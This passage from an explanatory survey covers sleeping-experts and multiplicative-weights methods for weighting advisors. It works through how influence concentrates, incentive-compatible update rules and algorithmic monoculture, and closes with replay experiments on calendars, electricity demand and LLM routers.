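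$$s_i=\sum_{c\,:\,i\text{ leads in }c}v_c.$$

Influence therefore spreads only if different advisors lead in contexts that each contain a substantial share of the questions. If one advisor leads in contexts that make up 95% of the questions, the effective number cannot exceed $1/0.95^2$, or 1.11, even if fifty specialists divide the rest. The mix of questions matters as much as the advisors' skill. If the accuracies stay the same but the mix changes to 90% medical letters, 6% legal and 4% consumer, the effective number drops from 2.6 to 1.2.

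Trust by domain can also concentrate influence. Suppose one advisor is right on 81% of medical letters and 80% of legal ones, and a second is right on 80% of medical letters and 89% of legal ones. If 90% of the letters are medical, both have an overall accuracy of 80.9%. Their overall scores are the same, so each keeps about half of the weight and the effective number of advisors is close to 2. Choosing the better advisor in each domain raises accuracy to 81.8%, but it gives the first advisor 90% of the decisions and reduces the effective number to 1.2.

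### Who controls the contexts and the list of advisors

The charity may not have a separate context for each subject. Here is the result of merging contexts in the first version of the example, with the same advisors and the same letters:

| Contexts on the list | Shares of A, B and C | Accuracy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All letters together | 100%, 0%, 0% | 83.0% | 1.0 |
| Medical and legal merged; consumer | 80%, 0%, 20% | 87.0% | 1.5 |
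| Medical and consumer merged; legal | 70%, 30%, 0% | 85.4% | 1.7 |
| Medical; legal and consumer merged | 50%, 50%, 0% | 85.8% | 2.0 |
| All three separate | 50%, 30%, 20% | 89.4% | 2.6 |

C is the best consumer advisor by 18 points, but it gets no work if the charity merges consumer letters with either of the other subjects. A's supplier would want medical letters merged with legal ones, because that raises A's share from 50% to 80%. An institution that lets a supplier define the contexts therefore also lets it influence who gets the work.

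Routers give their operators similar power. A router sends each question to one of several models or people, and its operator chooses the candidates and what counts as a good match. *LLM Routing as Reasoning* (2026) examined a router that recommends language models. The router passed over 93% of the available models under one kind of instruction and 80% under another. When users stated no requirements, it still favoured cheaper models that could handle long inputs and outputs, and it never recommended those with the lowest intelligence rating. A user who sees only the recommendation cannot tell such built-in preferences from a judgement about the question.

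Routers may also come to rely on one model without anyone intending it. According to *LLMRank* (2025), many routing methods learn to send most queries to the best single model at a given cost. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes a router trained mostly on examples where the smallest model was the right choice. It learned to pick that model almost every time. On MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, it scored 54%, compared with about 82% for a perfect choice of model on every question. No router could close the whole gap, since a perfect choice made in hindsight also benefits from lucky guesses. But this router relied on a weak model, so accuracy can't justify the concentration.

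A longer list of candidates may not help much. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) found that listing more than two models gained at most one percentage point, even with perfect knowledge of how hard each query was. In the example's terms, few queries came from contexts where a third model had a useful lead. When a commercial router did worse than random routing, its list of models was the more likely cause.

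Counting advisors can also overstate the number of independent parties with influence. If one firm owns both A and C in the first version of the example, the shares by owner are 70% and 30%, and the effective number of owners is 1.7, compared with 2.6 for advisors. Models from different firms may also share a base model, and *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten agents built on one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

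Owners can also gain from registering copies. In the earlier example of two advisors with accuracies of 83% and 81%, suppose the owner of the worse one enters it nine times. If all ten entries start with equal weights and the learner uses the standard rate for ten advisors, the better advisor has 63% of the weight after 1,000 rounds, compared with 82% without the copies. After 10,000 rounds, the copies make no real difference.

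The advantage lasts longer if the learner has to consult each entry to find out how good it is. Shin, Lee and Ok (2021), in *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication*, studied a standard algorithm that rates little-tried options optimistically. Each copy gets its own trials, so every owner's best strategy is to register as many copies as possible, and the learner may spend most of its rounds on bad advisors. They propose choosing an owner first, based on the combined record of that owner's advisors, and then choosing one of those advisors. Extra copies then compete for the same owner's trials. If owners respond by not registering copies, the learner's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

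### Advisors who want more influence

Advisors may care about being followed as well as about being right. Under multiplicative weights, an advisor can sometimes gain more weight by forecasting something other than what it believes. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one advisor thinks an event has a 50% chance and all the others forecast 0%. With ten advisors, squared loss and a learning rate of 0.5, the dissenter maximises its expected share of the next decision by forecasting about 62%.

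If the event happens, the other advisors lose a lot of weight, so each bit of weight the dissenter keeps is a larger fraction of the total. The dissenter therefore gains by leaning towards that outcome in its forecast. This raises its expected share only from 12.57% to 12.66%, but it gives the learner a forecast 12 points away from what the dissenter believes. At a learning rate of 0.05, the dissenter's best forecast is about 51%, so slow learning removes most of the incentive to misreport.

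Freeman and colleagues remove the rest with a different update. In their rule, the share of advisor $i$ becomes

$$p_{t+1,i}=p_{t,i}\Bigl(1-\eta\bigl(\ell_{t,i}-\textstyle\sum_j p_{t,j}\,\ell_{t,j}\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The new share is a linear function of the advisor's own loss, so an advisor maximises its expected share by minimising its expected loss. Under squared loss, an honest forecast does this. The regret is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$, which is 66 for three advisors and 1,000 questions. The bound for the specialist aggregation rule is 23, almost three times tighter, but both bounds grow at the same rate.

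That rule makes honesty optimal for an advisor who thinks only about the next round, but not necessarily for one hoping for a contract at the end of the year. In *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) found the first method with vanishing average regret for such longer-term advisors. Before each round, the learner assigns penalty points afresh. For each past question, it picks one advisor at random and gives that advisor a point with probability $\frac12+\frac14\ell$, where $\ell$ is the advisor's loss on the question. It then follows the advisor with the fewest points. Honest forecasts are optimal as long as the advisors believe that the questions are unrelated.

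This protection raises the regret from order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ to order $\sqrt{TN}$, ignoring a factor of $\ln T$. For 100 advisors and 10,000 questions, that is an increase from 215 to 1,000. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no truthful method can do much better, but have not proved it.

Both methods assume that every advisor answers every question. Advisors who can abstain have other strategies. An advisor's weight depends on how it does relative to others who answered the same question, so it gains by answering only where the others are weak, not by answering only easy letters. The charity generally wants advisors to choose letters this way, but problems arise when an advisor uses weight earned in one subject to claim expertise in another. Suppose a doctor has made 40 fewer errors than a lawyer on medical letters, and then starts answering legal ones, where the doctor errs 30 percentage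 points more often. If each has only one weight, it takes $40/0.3$, or about 133, legal letters before the lawyer catches up, whatever the learning rate. With separate weights for each context, the doctor and the lawyer would start with equal weight on legal letters.

Groups that supply advisors can also gain by withholding one, as in Blum and Lykouris's steady-advisors example. Running a separate multiplicative-weights algorithm for each cell removes this incentive, because each algorithm does about as well as the best advisor in its cell and no better. No one has yet shown whether an efficient algorithm can do the same without listing all the cells.

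### Learning only from the advisor consulted

A charity that pays for advice may buy only one opinion per letter. It then learns how that advisor did and nothing about the others. The usual correction is to divide each observed loss by the probability with which the charity chose that advisor. If the charity consults a doctor one time in ten, each of the doctor's errors counts as ten, which on average makes up for the letters the doctor never saw.

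Nguyen and Mehta (2024), in *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits*, apply this correction to advisors who may abstain. If $A_t$ advisors are awake in round $t$, their method keeps the expected regret against each of $N$ advisors below

$$\sqrt{2\ln N\,\textstyle\sum_t A_t}.$$

With 10,000 questions and ten advisors who are always awake, the bound is 679. The specialist aggregation rule has a bound of 107 when the learner sees every answer. If only three advisors are awake at a time, the first bound falls to 372.

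Specialists who are rarely awake fare worse. Blum and Mansour's separate rates protect them only when the learner sees every advisor's answer. Nguyen and Mehta prove that when the learner sees only one opinion per question, no algorithm with the best possible overall guarantee can also give every advisor a similar guarantee. The regret for some advisor can grow in proportion to the number of questions it answers. For example, the learner may never consult a rare-disease specialist often enough to find out how good they are.

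A learner that doesn't deliberately explore can get stuck with a bad choice. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives the classic example, in which the learner tries each of two advisors once and from then on follows the one with the better average. Suppose the advisors are right 90% and 80% of the time. With probability $0.1\times0.8$, or 8%, the better advisor is wrong on its trial and the worse one is right. The learner then never returns to the better advisor, because its average stays at 0 while the other's stays above 0. Over 10,000 letters, this leads to about 1,000 extra errors.

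More trials at the start reduce the danger but don't remove it. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, analysed customers who each see all past ratings of two products and buy the one that looks better. They proved that the probability of nearly everyone ending up with the worse product doesn't shrink to zero as the number of customers grows. Mild optimism about the less familiar product isn't enough to prevent this, but a small fraction of strongly optimistic customers can do most of the exploring for everyone.

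Trust by domain gives such accidents more chances to happen. With the same 8% risk in each of three contexts, the chance that at least one of them gets locked in is 22%, though each mistake affects fewer letters. Separate institutions are less likely to all make the same mistake. If three charities try the two advisors independently and keep separate records, all three have this bad start in only about 1 in 2,000 cases.

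Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, prove a more general result for groups that share a few initial trials and then keep separate records. Over a long enough run, several such groups together are more likely than one group with a shared record to produce the evidence that identifies the better of two options. Hedden and Raghavan add that most large platforms already experiment on purpose, and that a few people who ignore the recommendations may be enough to produce this evidence.

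### Floors, mixing and caps

An institution can stop one advisor from taking everything by setting rules on the weights. Here is what some rules would do in the second version of the three-context example, where A leads in every context:

| Rule | Shares of A, B and C | Accuracy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100%, 0%, 0% | 90.4% | 1.0 |
| Each advisor gets at least 10% in every context | 80%, 10%, 10% | 88.0% | 1.5 |
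| Nobody gets more than 50% in any context; the runner-up takes the rest | 50%, 40%, 10% | 87.4% | 2.4 |
| Nobody gets more than 50% overall; others decide where they are closest to A | 50%, 30%, 20% | 89.4% | 2.6 |

The overall cap loses the least accuracy and spreads influence the most, because it keeps A on the medical letters, where the others are at least ten points behind. The other two rules assign some of those letters to B or C. But to apply an overall cap this way, the learner has to know the best advisor's lead in each context well enough to tell where using another advisor would lose little accuracy.

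These figures are for a learner that picks one advisor at random according to the shares. If the learner averages forecasts instead and the loss function is convex, its loss can't be higher and may be lower.

A floor meant only to keep the learner informed can be much smaller. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) studies truthful rules for learners that see only the consulted advisor's result. Under one of these rules, the learner sets aside a small share of its choices and divides it equally among all advisors. For ten advisors and 10,000 questions, this share is about 2.4% if the unstated constant in the paper's formula is one, which guarantees each advisor about 24 consultations. An earlier version of the rule, by Freeman and colleagues, had regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Zimmert and Marinov lower this to about $\sqrt{NT}$ by making a small correction to the losses. In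 this example, regret falls from 1,000 to 316, leaving out constants and logarithms. But if one advisor holds all the remaining weight, the effective number of advisors is still only 1.04, so a floor large enough for learning does almost nothing to spread influence.

At the other extreme, the learner could give every owner equal turns. Shin and colleagues note that this makes copies useless, but regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the example, if each advisor had a different owner, accuracy would stay at 82.2%, and the learner would make about eight more errors per hundred letters than by following A alone.

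Fixed-share mixing is an update rule that sets a floor on the weight of each awake advisor. Devaine and colleagues adapted it to advisors who may abstain, so that the learner can keep up when the best advisor changes. After each round, the learner takes a fraction $\alpha$ of the weight of every advisor who stays awake and all the weight of those who fall asleep, then divides the total equally among the advisors awake in the next round. If $k$ advisors are awake, each has at least $\alpha/k$ of the weight in the decision.

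Even a small $\alpha$ can have a large effect. The advisors in the earlier example had accuracies of 83% and 81%. If their errors are evenly spread and the learning rate is the one for 1,000 rounds, the better advisor's weight settles at about 51% when $\alpha=5\%$, and the learner gives up half of the two-point lead. When $\alpha=0.1\%$, that weight settles at about 77%. The pull towards equal weights has to be weak compared with how fast the weights respond to errors, or the learner will ignore the advisors' records.

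The rule also keeps no weight for sleeping advisors. A doctor who sleeps through one legal letter returns with an equal part of the redistributed weight, however good the doctor's medical record was. The charity can avoid this by running the rule separately within each context, because the doctor is then awake in every medical round.

### When following the best advisor does harm

Consider a single letter and a choice between single advisors. If A really is the best on every subject, people who write to the charity are better off when A decides everything, and an effective number of 1 does them no harm. This argument doesn't cover combinations of advisors, or what happens when many institutions follow the same one.

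Suppose three advisors are each right on 85% of yes-or-no questions and err independently. Their majority vote is right 93.9% of the time, which beats a fourth advisor who is right 90% of the time. A learner that follows the advisor with the best individual record would ignore all three. The vote's advantage depends on the three making different errors. If they are all right or all wrong together on 44% of questions and independent on the rest, the vote's accuracy drops to 90%, and with more overlap it does worse than the fourth advisor.

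Research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, addresses the second problem. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than each private judgement it replaces. In their model, two firms hire in random order from the same pool of candidates. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses the shared algorithm.

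In a small example, two firms take turns hiring from three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. When a firm makes its own ranking, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes that ranking half as likely. For the algorithm the factor is 0.46, so it is slightly more accurate. It puts the best candidate first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for a firm. Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other one does. But the two hires together are worth 2.472 on average if both firms use it, and 2.483 if both make their own rankings. When they share the algorithm's ranking, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it made its own ranking, it would judge the remaining candidates independently of any mistake in the first firm's ranking.

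The loss in this example is about half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which measures the loss in a closely related model, concludes that monoculture is "not that bad". Hedden and Raghavan show that whenever firms choose freely between shared and private rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach, and the gap is usually much smaller. They also point out that the case for diversity assumes independent errors, but people share biases and algorithms often share training data.

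Hedden and Raghavan also reply that one system can pool many judgements. In their simulations of hiring, firms that each used a separate noisy estimate chose better candidates than firms that shared a single estimate of the same quality. Firms that shared the average of all the separate estimates did best. This result supports central learners like those that sleeping-experts methods provide, as long as they combine advisors and have not put all their weight on A. Hedden and Raghavan concede that pooling may be impractical, because someone still has to pay for all the separate judgements.

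They are also sceptical of the objection that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. That argument doesn't carry over to advice, because one person getting a good reply doesn't stop anyone else from getting one. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) describes a measure by Bommasani and colleagues called systemic failure, the probability that every decision-maker turns a person down. The equivalent here is a person who writes to three charities and gets three wrong replies. If all three charities follow one advisor with an accuracy of 90%, this happens to 10% of people. If they follow three independent advisors with accuracies of 85%, it happens to about 0.3%, although each charity makes more errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that the work of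 Bommasani and colleagues suggests systems built on the same model tend to fail the same people. Three charities using different products built on the same model may therefore still be closer to the case of a single shared advisor.

Concentration also makes it harder to notice when the leader should change. Suppose A is right on 92% of consumer letters and an update raises C from 90% to 97%. A charity that pays only for A's opinion never finds out that C has improved. C would need roughly 47 consultations before its record was clearly above 92%. That would take 470 consumer letters if C gets a tenth of them, or 4,700 if it gets one in a hundred. Before the update, giving C a tenth of the consumer letters led to two extra errors per thousand letters, whereas staying with A after the update leads to fifty extra errors per thousand.

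## Tests on recorded data, from calendars to language models

Regret bounds have to hold for the worst possible sequence of questions, and the calculations in the last section used invented accuracies. Several researchers have also tested these methods on real questions by replaying recorded data. They give the learner old questions one at a time, along with the advisors' answers, and reveal each outcome only after the learner has answered. Because the outcomes are already on file, the researchers can also calculate exactly what any benchmark would have scored. The most demanding benchmark is perfect choice, which follows the best awake advisor on every question. No learner is guaranteed to match it, because it requires knowing the outcomes in advance.

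A replay is good evidence about accuracy as long as decisions don't change outcomes. A forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand, for example, hardly affects how much electricity people use. The evidence is less clear when people see suggestions and may accept them, because the recorded answer may depend on what an earlier system suggested. The recorded advisors also gave their answers before the learner existed, so a replay can't show whether they would exaggerate or enter copies of themselves to gain influence. And a researcher can rerun the data with dozens of learning rates and report the best one, which nobody could have known to pick at the time.

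### Calendar entries and news stories

Blum's calendar experiment is one of the earliest of these tests. An existing system, the Calendar Apprentice, suggested a location, duration, start time and weekday for each new meeting, and the user could accept or overrule the suggestions. Every night the system built a decision tree from the latest 180 meetings. Blum replayed 1,685 entries from two years of computer scientist Tom Mitchell's calendar and 554 from a second user's.

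Blum compared two kinds of advisor. An always-on advisor looks at two features of a meeting, such as the type of event and the position of the people attending. It finds the last five meetings with the same values for both features and predicts the most common outcome among them. If the combination is new, it predicts the most common outcome overall. A specialist does the same for only one combination of values and sleeps through everything else. These are the average shares of correct predictions over the four tasks:

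| | Existing system | Always-on advisors | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user, 11 to 16 features | 53% | 57% | 63% |
| First user, 34 features | | 63% | 65% |
| Second user, 11 to 16 features | 43% | 58% | 62% |
| Second user, 34 features | | 58% | 63% |

The comparison with the existing system is a little unfair, because Blum's learners updated after every meeting and the existing system only overnight. When Blum made the specialists wait until the end of the day too, they still led clearly, averaging 59% and 56% on the smaller sets of features. The specialists' lead over the always-on advisors varied: for the first user, it was 12 percentage points on start times but only one on weekdays. With more features, the average gap shrank from six points to two.

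The 34 features form 561 pairs, and at most one specialist per pair is awake for each meeting. By the first user's last meeting, 59,731 specialists existed and 561 of them voted. Blum proves an error bound that does not depend on the total number of specialists. If $r$ specialists are never wrong, at least one of these is awake for every meeting, and at most $n$ specialists are awake at a time, the learner makes at most $2r\log_{3/2}(3n)$ errors.

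Blum's update rule differs from the ones described so far. It halves a specialist's weight when the specialist is wrong, but raises the weight by half only when the specialist is right and the combined answer is wrong, so that specialists don't gain influence by being right on easy meetings. Suppose one specialist covers meetings within the department and another covers meetings with the dean. The first has been awake for 20 routine meetings and the second for three, and both specialists and the combined answer were right every time. If every right answer multiplied a weight by 3/2, the department specialist would now have about 985 times the weight of the dean's specialist. If the two then began to disagree and the dean's specialist was right each time, the learner would make seven errors before switching. Under Blum's rule, both still have a weight of 1, and the learner switches after at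 most one error. Blum found that raising weights after every right answer reduced accuracy on the real data.

The specialists' lead came from their weights, and abstaining on unfamiliar meetings made little difference by itself. Specialists have a separate weight for each combination of their two features, while an always-on advisor has one weight for all combinations. Specialists' weights can also rise, while always-on advisors' weights only fall after errors. Blum removed both differences by running the two methods with all weights fixed at 1, so the only remaining difference was that always-on advisors guessed about new combinations. The two methods then did about equally well. Fixing the weights lowered the specialists' average from 63% to 52% for the first user and from 62% to 56% for the second. The published figures don't show whether the lead came from having separate weights or from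 the rule for raising them.

The learner as a whole can also abstain. Blum let it make a prediction only when the leading answer had a large enough share of the vote. It then made predictions for half of the first user's meetings and got their duration right 86% of the time, compared with 71% when it made predictions for all of them.

William Cohen and Yoram Singer tested specialists on large collections of text in *Context-Sensitive Learning Methods for Text Categorization* (1999). Their specialists were short phrases, each awake only for documents that contained it. The method did well across a range of categorization tasks and generally beat earlier methods, but so did RIPPER, a program that learns if-then rules and has no sleeping advisors. Cohen and Singer took this as support for using context in general, and it is weaker evidence for the merits of this particular algorithm.

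### Electricity demand

Devaine and colleagues replayed two files from the French electricity company EDF. The Slovakian file has forecasts from 35 models for 2005 to 2007. They report results for 11:00 to 12:00 on 1,095 days. They had no information about how the models worked or why the models abstained.

For France they built 24 forecasters themselves and tested them on half-hourly demand over 320 days from September 2007 to August 2008, leaving out public holidays and the Christmas period. Fifteen were versions of the model that EDF's research centre used in its operations. Twelve of these differed from that model only in how they treated heating, so they slept through the summer. Eight more used a flexible type of regression and slept when practitioners expected them to do badly, such as around public holidays. The last looked for similar days in the past and was always awake. Every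 day at noon, the learner forecast the next 24 hours.

The errors below are root mean square errors (the square root of the average squared error). Typical demand was about 703 megawatts (MW) in the Slovakian file and 56 gigawatts (GW) in the French one. Except where noted, the learners set their own learning rates as they went along.

| | Slovakia (MW) | France (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single forecaster, in hindsight | 30.4 | 0.782 |
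| Equal weights for all awake forecasters | 31.1 | 0.724 |
| Best fixed mixture, in hindsight | 29.2 | 0.683 |
| Weights based on per-advisor regret | 30.7 | 0.724 |
| The same, competing with mixtures | 28.4 | 0.640 |
| Specialist aggregation rule | | 0.723 |
| The same, competing with mixtures | 28.2 (rate chosen in hindsight) | 0.640 |
| Fixed-share mixing | 27.8 | 0.658 |
| The same, competing with mixtures | 28.5 | 0.623 |
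| Perfect choice | 9.4 | 0.223 |

In Slovakia, the best rule's error was 9% lower than the best single forecaster's and 11% lower than that of equal weights, which require no learning. In France, the best rule's error was lower by 20% and 14%. But the two plain rules that compete with the best single forecaster did no better than equal weights in France, and the one tested in Slovakia did barely better. Low per-advisor regret, the guarantee that defines the field, therefore helped little here by itself. The gains came from competing with mixtures and from fixed-share mixing, which lets the learner keep up when the best forecaster changes.

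The French figures also show that an advisor's own average can be misleading. The best single forecaster looks worse than a plain average of everyone, partly because its error counts only the half-hours when it was awake, and the French forecasters tended to be awake in difficult periods. In Slovakia, some good forecasters abstained when everyone awake did badly, which made their averages look better. Knowing which forecasters were awake helped only a little in choosing which one to follow. The Slovakian data contained 74 different sets of awake forecasters over the three years. Following the best forecaster for each set, chosen in hindsight, would have lowered the error only from 30.4 to 29.1, although the best mixture for each set would have lowered it to 24.5.

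The learning rates recommended by theory performed badly. On the French data they were so low that the rules practically weighted the experts equally, and for one of the Slovakian rules the best rate was about 5,000 times the recommended one. Devaine and colleagues therefore ran many rates side by side and at each step used the one with the lowest total loss so far. This worked nearly as well as choosing the best rate in hindsight, but they offer no guarantee for it.

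In plots of the Slovakian weights over time, the rules kept shifting weight among all the forecasters instead of settling on a few. Rules that compete with mixtures have a reason to keep several forecasters. Devaine and colleagues also tested something close to counting by owner. They gave each of the three types of model a third of the starting weight, instead of weighting all 24 French forecasters equally, so that the fifteen variants of EDF's model no longer held most of it. This reduced the error of the plain regret-based rule from 0.724 to 0.696 but made almost no difference to the version that competes with mixtures.

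Large misses were also less frequent. These can matter more to a power company than the average error, because they can lead to penalties or blackouts. Fixed-share mixing was especially accurate from noon to 21:00, soon after each day's forecast, and slightly worse than the best fixed mixture from 6:00 to noon, when its information was oldest.

Later work on French demand reached similar conclusions. Pierre Gaillard and Yannig Goude, two of the same researchers, reported in 2015 that combining forecasts improved accuracy significantly, and that deliberately building more varied forecasters improved it further. During the first Covid lockdown, ordinary models failed because people's habits had suddenly changed. David Obst and colleagues found in a 2021 study that models that adapted to recent data did much better, and that combining them improved forecasts further. Like Blum's result, neither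 of these isolates the effect of abstention.

### From sleeping experts to contextual bandits

Blum's specialists, Cohen and Singer's phrases and the electricity rules are all true sleeping-experts methods, but the recent experiments with language models are not. A language model will answer almost any prompt, so no advisor is asleep. Every answer also costs money, so a router usually calls only one model per question. Most researchers treat this as a contextual bandit problem, in which the learner sees a description of the question, picks one option and observes only that option's reward.

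A standard algorithm of this kind is LinUCB. It turns each prompt into a list of numbers $x$ that describes its wording and meaning. For each model $a$, a regression on the prompts that the model has already answered gives a list of coefficients $\hat\theta_a$. The router then calls the model with the highest score,

$$x^\top\hat\theta_a+\alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x}.$$

The first term is the predicted reward. The matrix $A_a$ summarises the prompts that the model has answered so far, so the second term is large if few of them resembled the new one. This term makes the router try models whose abilities on such prompts are still uncertain, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of this effect.

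This is also a way to trust advisors by domain, but nobody has to list the contexts. What the router learns from one prompt carries over to others with similar descriptions. However, unlike sleeping-experts methods, the router assumes that each model's expected reward is a linear function of $x$. If that assumption is false, the usual guarantee doesn't apply.

Variants differ mainly in the feedback they learn from. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, describes one router that starts from records of human preferences and then updates from its own results, and another that learns only from which of two answers was better. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a router only on the chosen model's results, because those are the only results available to a deployed router. *Conversational Generalized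 Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback* (2026) compares a router for four models with a designated best model for each of four tasks, which is close to the comparison used in per-context regret. Part of the feedback in that test is synthetic.

Among the routing papers, *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs* (2025) is the closest to sleeping experts. New models keep arriving, and the learner decides which ones to keep active under a limit on their number. A model is unavailable because the operator hasn't deployed it, not because it abstains on a question. Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2026), in *Policy Regret for Embedding Model Routing*, study search systems that choose among several models for matching queries with items. They mention sleeping bandits as a way to handle a changing stock of items but treat that as a separate problem. They reject the best single model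 as a benchmark, arguing that it ignores the differences between queries.

### A router for ten models

*OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on which models a router chooses. Employees of the company that sells the router wrote the paper. The router chose among ten models, two each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It was tested on the 8,400 prompts of RouterArena, a public benchmark that scores routers out of 100, mostly on accuracy but also on cost. The deployed version learned first from prompts with results from all ten models, then from further prompts with only the chosen model's result. It did not learn from the test prompts.

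| | Score | Share of the most-used model |
|---|---|---|
| Always DeepSeek-chat, the best single model | 70.3 | 100% |
| LinUCB, seeing one result per prompt | 69.8 | 15.5% |
| Thompson sampling, seeing one result per prompt | 70.0 | 72.8% |
| LinUCB with some random choices | 70.7 | 20.0% |
| LinUCB after trying every model in turn | 70.7 | 18.2% |
| Deployed version | 72.1 | 19.7% |
| Router fitted to the test prompts, seeing all results | 74.1 | 31.8% |
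| Perfect choice | 80.7 | 39.4% |

Thompson sampling, another bandit algorithm, explores by adding random noise to its estimates. Both Thompson sampling and plain LinUCB did slightly worse than always calling DeepSeek-chat, although one sent nearly three quarters of the prompts to a single model and the other spread them over all ten.

The deployed version was right on 75.5% of prompts, compared with 70.3% for DeepSeek-chat. It cost $1.00 per thousand prompts instead of $0.10, so the extra 90 cents bought about 53 more right answers, which is good value for most purposes. Perfect choice of model for each prompt would still have scored far higher, partly because it gets credit for lucky guesses.

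In one of these experiments, Bao and colleagues removed the description of the prompt, so the router had only one overall score per model. It then sent every prompt to DeepSeek-chat. With the description, the best fitted version used all ten models and sent DeepSeek-chat about 32% of the prompts, and the score rose from 70.3 to 74.1. Trust by domain therefore improved accuracy and spread influence across more models, as in the charity's first example. But this version was fitted with access to the test prompts and every model's results on them, so it shows the best this type of router could do.

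The deployed router spread prompts over more models than perfect choice would have, so not all of its spread reflects real differences in skill. The router's top share was 19.7%, which means the effective number of models was at least 5.1. With perfect choice, the top share would have been 39.4% and the effective number at most 5.1. Many of the router's decisions were close to ties, and rewording a prompt without changing its meaning led to a different model in 16.7% of cases. When Bao and colleagues resolved near-ties in favour of the model with the better overall record, that rate fell to 2.4%, and the score dropped by less than a point.

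### The cost of seeing one answer

How much does a router lose because it sees only the chosen model's result? Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, compared the two kinds of feedback on three public sets of prompts with recorded results for every model. They measured accuracy minus a penalty for cost. These are the averages when cost mattered least:

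| | Open LLM Leaderboard | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.382 | 0.451 | 0.587 |
| LinUCB, seeing one result per prompt | 0.488 | 0.628 | 0.758 |
| Their method, seeing one result per prompt | 0.533 | 0.675 | 0.772 |
| LinUCB, seeing all results | 0.563 | 0.684 | 0.796 |

If one language model fails on a prompt, similar models probably would too, so their method uses a separate predictor to estimate the results of some of the models that the router didn't call. These estimates may be wrong, so the method runs two learners side by side, one that uses the estimates and one that doesn't, and divides the decision between them with a rule much like Hedge. This recovered 85% of what LinUCB lost through limited feedback on RouterBench, 60% on the Open LLM Leaderboard and 36% on SPROUT. Still, choosing the best model for every prompt would have scored about 0.89 on RouterBench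 and 0.95 on SPROUT. So most of the remaining gap comes from the difficulty of predicting which model will succeed, and full feedback doesn't close it.

In many services, nobody checks the answers unless the operator pays for it. In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) limited their router to a fixed number of checks over 60,000 prompts. They call the models "experts", but all the models are always awake, and the method is a contextual bandit. In the data set, Nectar, GPT-4 had judged responses from six older models.

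With 1,000 checks, the total regret was 673 when each check covered all six models' responses and 3,583 when it covered only the response that the user received. Part of the difference is that the first kind of check produces six times as many ratings. But 10,000 checks of single responses, which produce more ratings than 1,000 checks of all six, still left a regret of 1,839. The operator would also have to pay for all six responses to each prompt it checks the first way. When each check covered one response, choosing the old prompts that would reduce the router's uncertainty the most lowered its regret from 2,538 to 1,839 with 10,000 checks.

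Nectar also gives an idea of how widely influence might spread if the best response were always chosen. GPT-4's two versions had the best response to 32% and 20% of the prompts, GPT-3.5's two versions to 18% and 9%, Mistral's model to 13% and Meta's to 7%. The effective number of models is therefore 4.8 out of six, but OpenAI owned four of them, so the effective number of owners is 1.5. The figure of 4.8 is probably too high, because luck also spreads the wins. Six equally good models whose responses varied only by luck would each win a sixth of the time, for an effective number of 6, and a router would have nothing to learn. The judge also belonged to one of the competing model families.

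### When one model leads almost everywhere

If the same model is best on nearly every type of prompt, the only reason to send some prompts elsewhere is to save money. Researchers at the company Fastino Labs tested this in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, using 26 models and 800 prompts on subjects including coding, mathematics and office work. They compared six commercial routers, in 14 settings, with a simple method that picks at random between a cheap strong model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the most accurate one, Claude Opus 5. By changing the odds, they could make this method cost exactly as much as each router.

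No router beat it, and the shortfalls ranged from 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error, to 10.5. The router with the smallest shortfall had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to their own training prompts. Orca's adaptive router, apparently a version of the one that Bao and colleagues describe, had the largest shortfall. The two results are compatible because a router can do better than any single model in its own pool and still do worse than a random choice from a better pool.

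The researchers explain the pattern with a model from educational testing, in which each language model has an ability $\theta$, each prompt has a difficulty $d$, and the chance of a right answer is $\sigma(\theta-d)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The benefit of calling the stronger of two models is then

$$\sigma(\theta_1-d)-\sigma(\theta_2-d).$$

With abilities of 2 and 0, the stronger model leads the weaker one by 4 points on very easy prompts ($d=-3$), 46 points on medium-difficulty prompts ($d=1$) and 4 points on very hard prompts ($d=5$). Because it leads at every difficulty, trust by domain would send it every prompt if cost didn't matter. The researchers also looked for specialisation, using a version of the statistical model that allows several kinds of ability, and found the specialisation too weak to be useful for routing.

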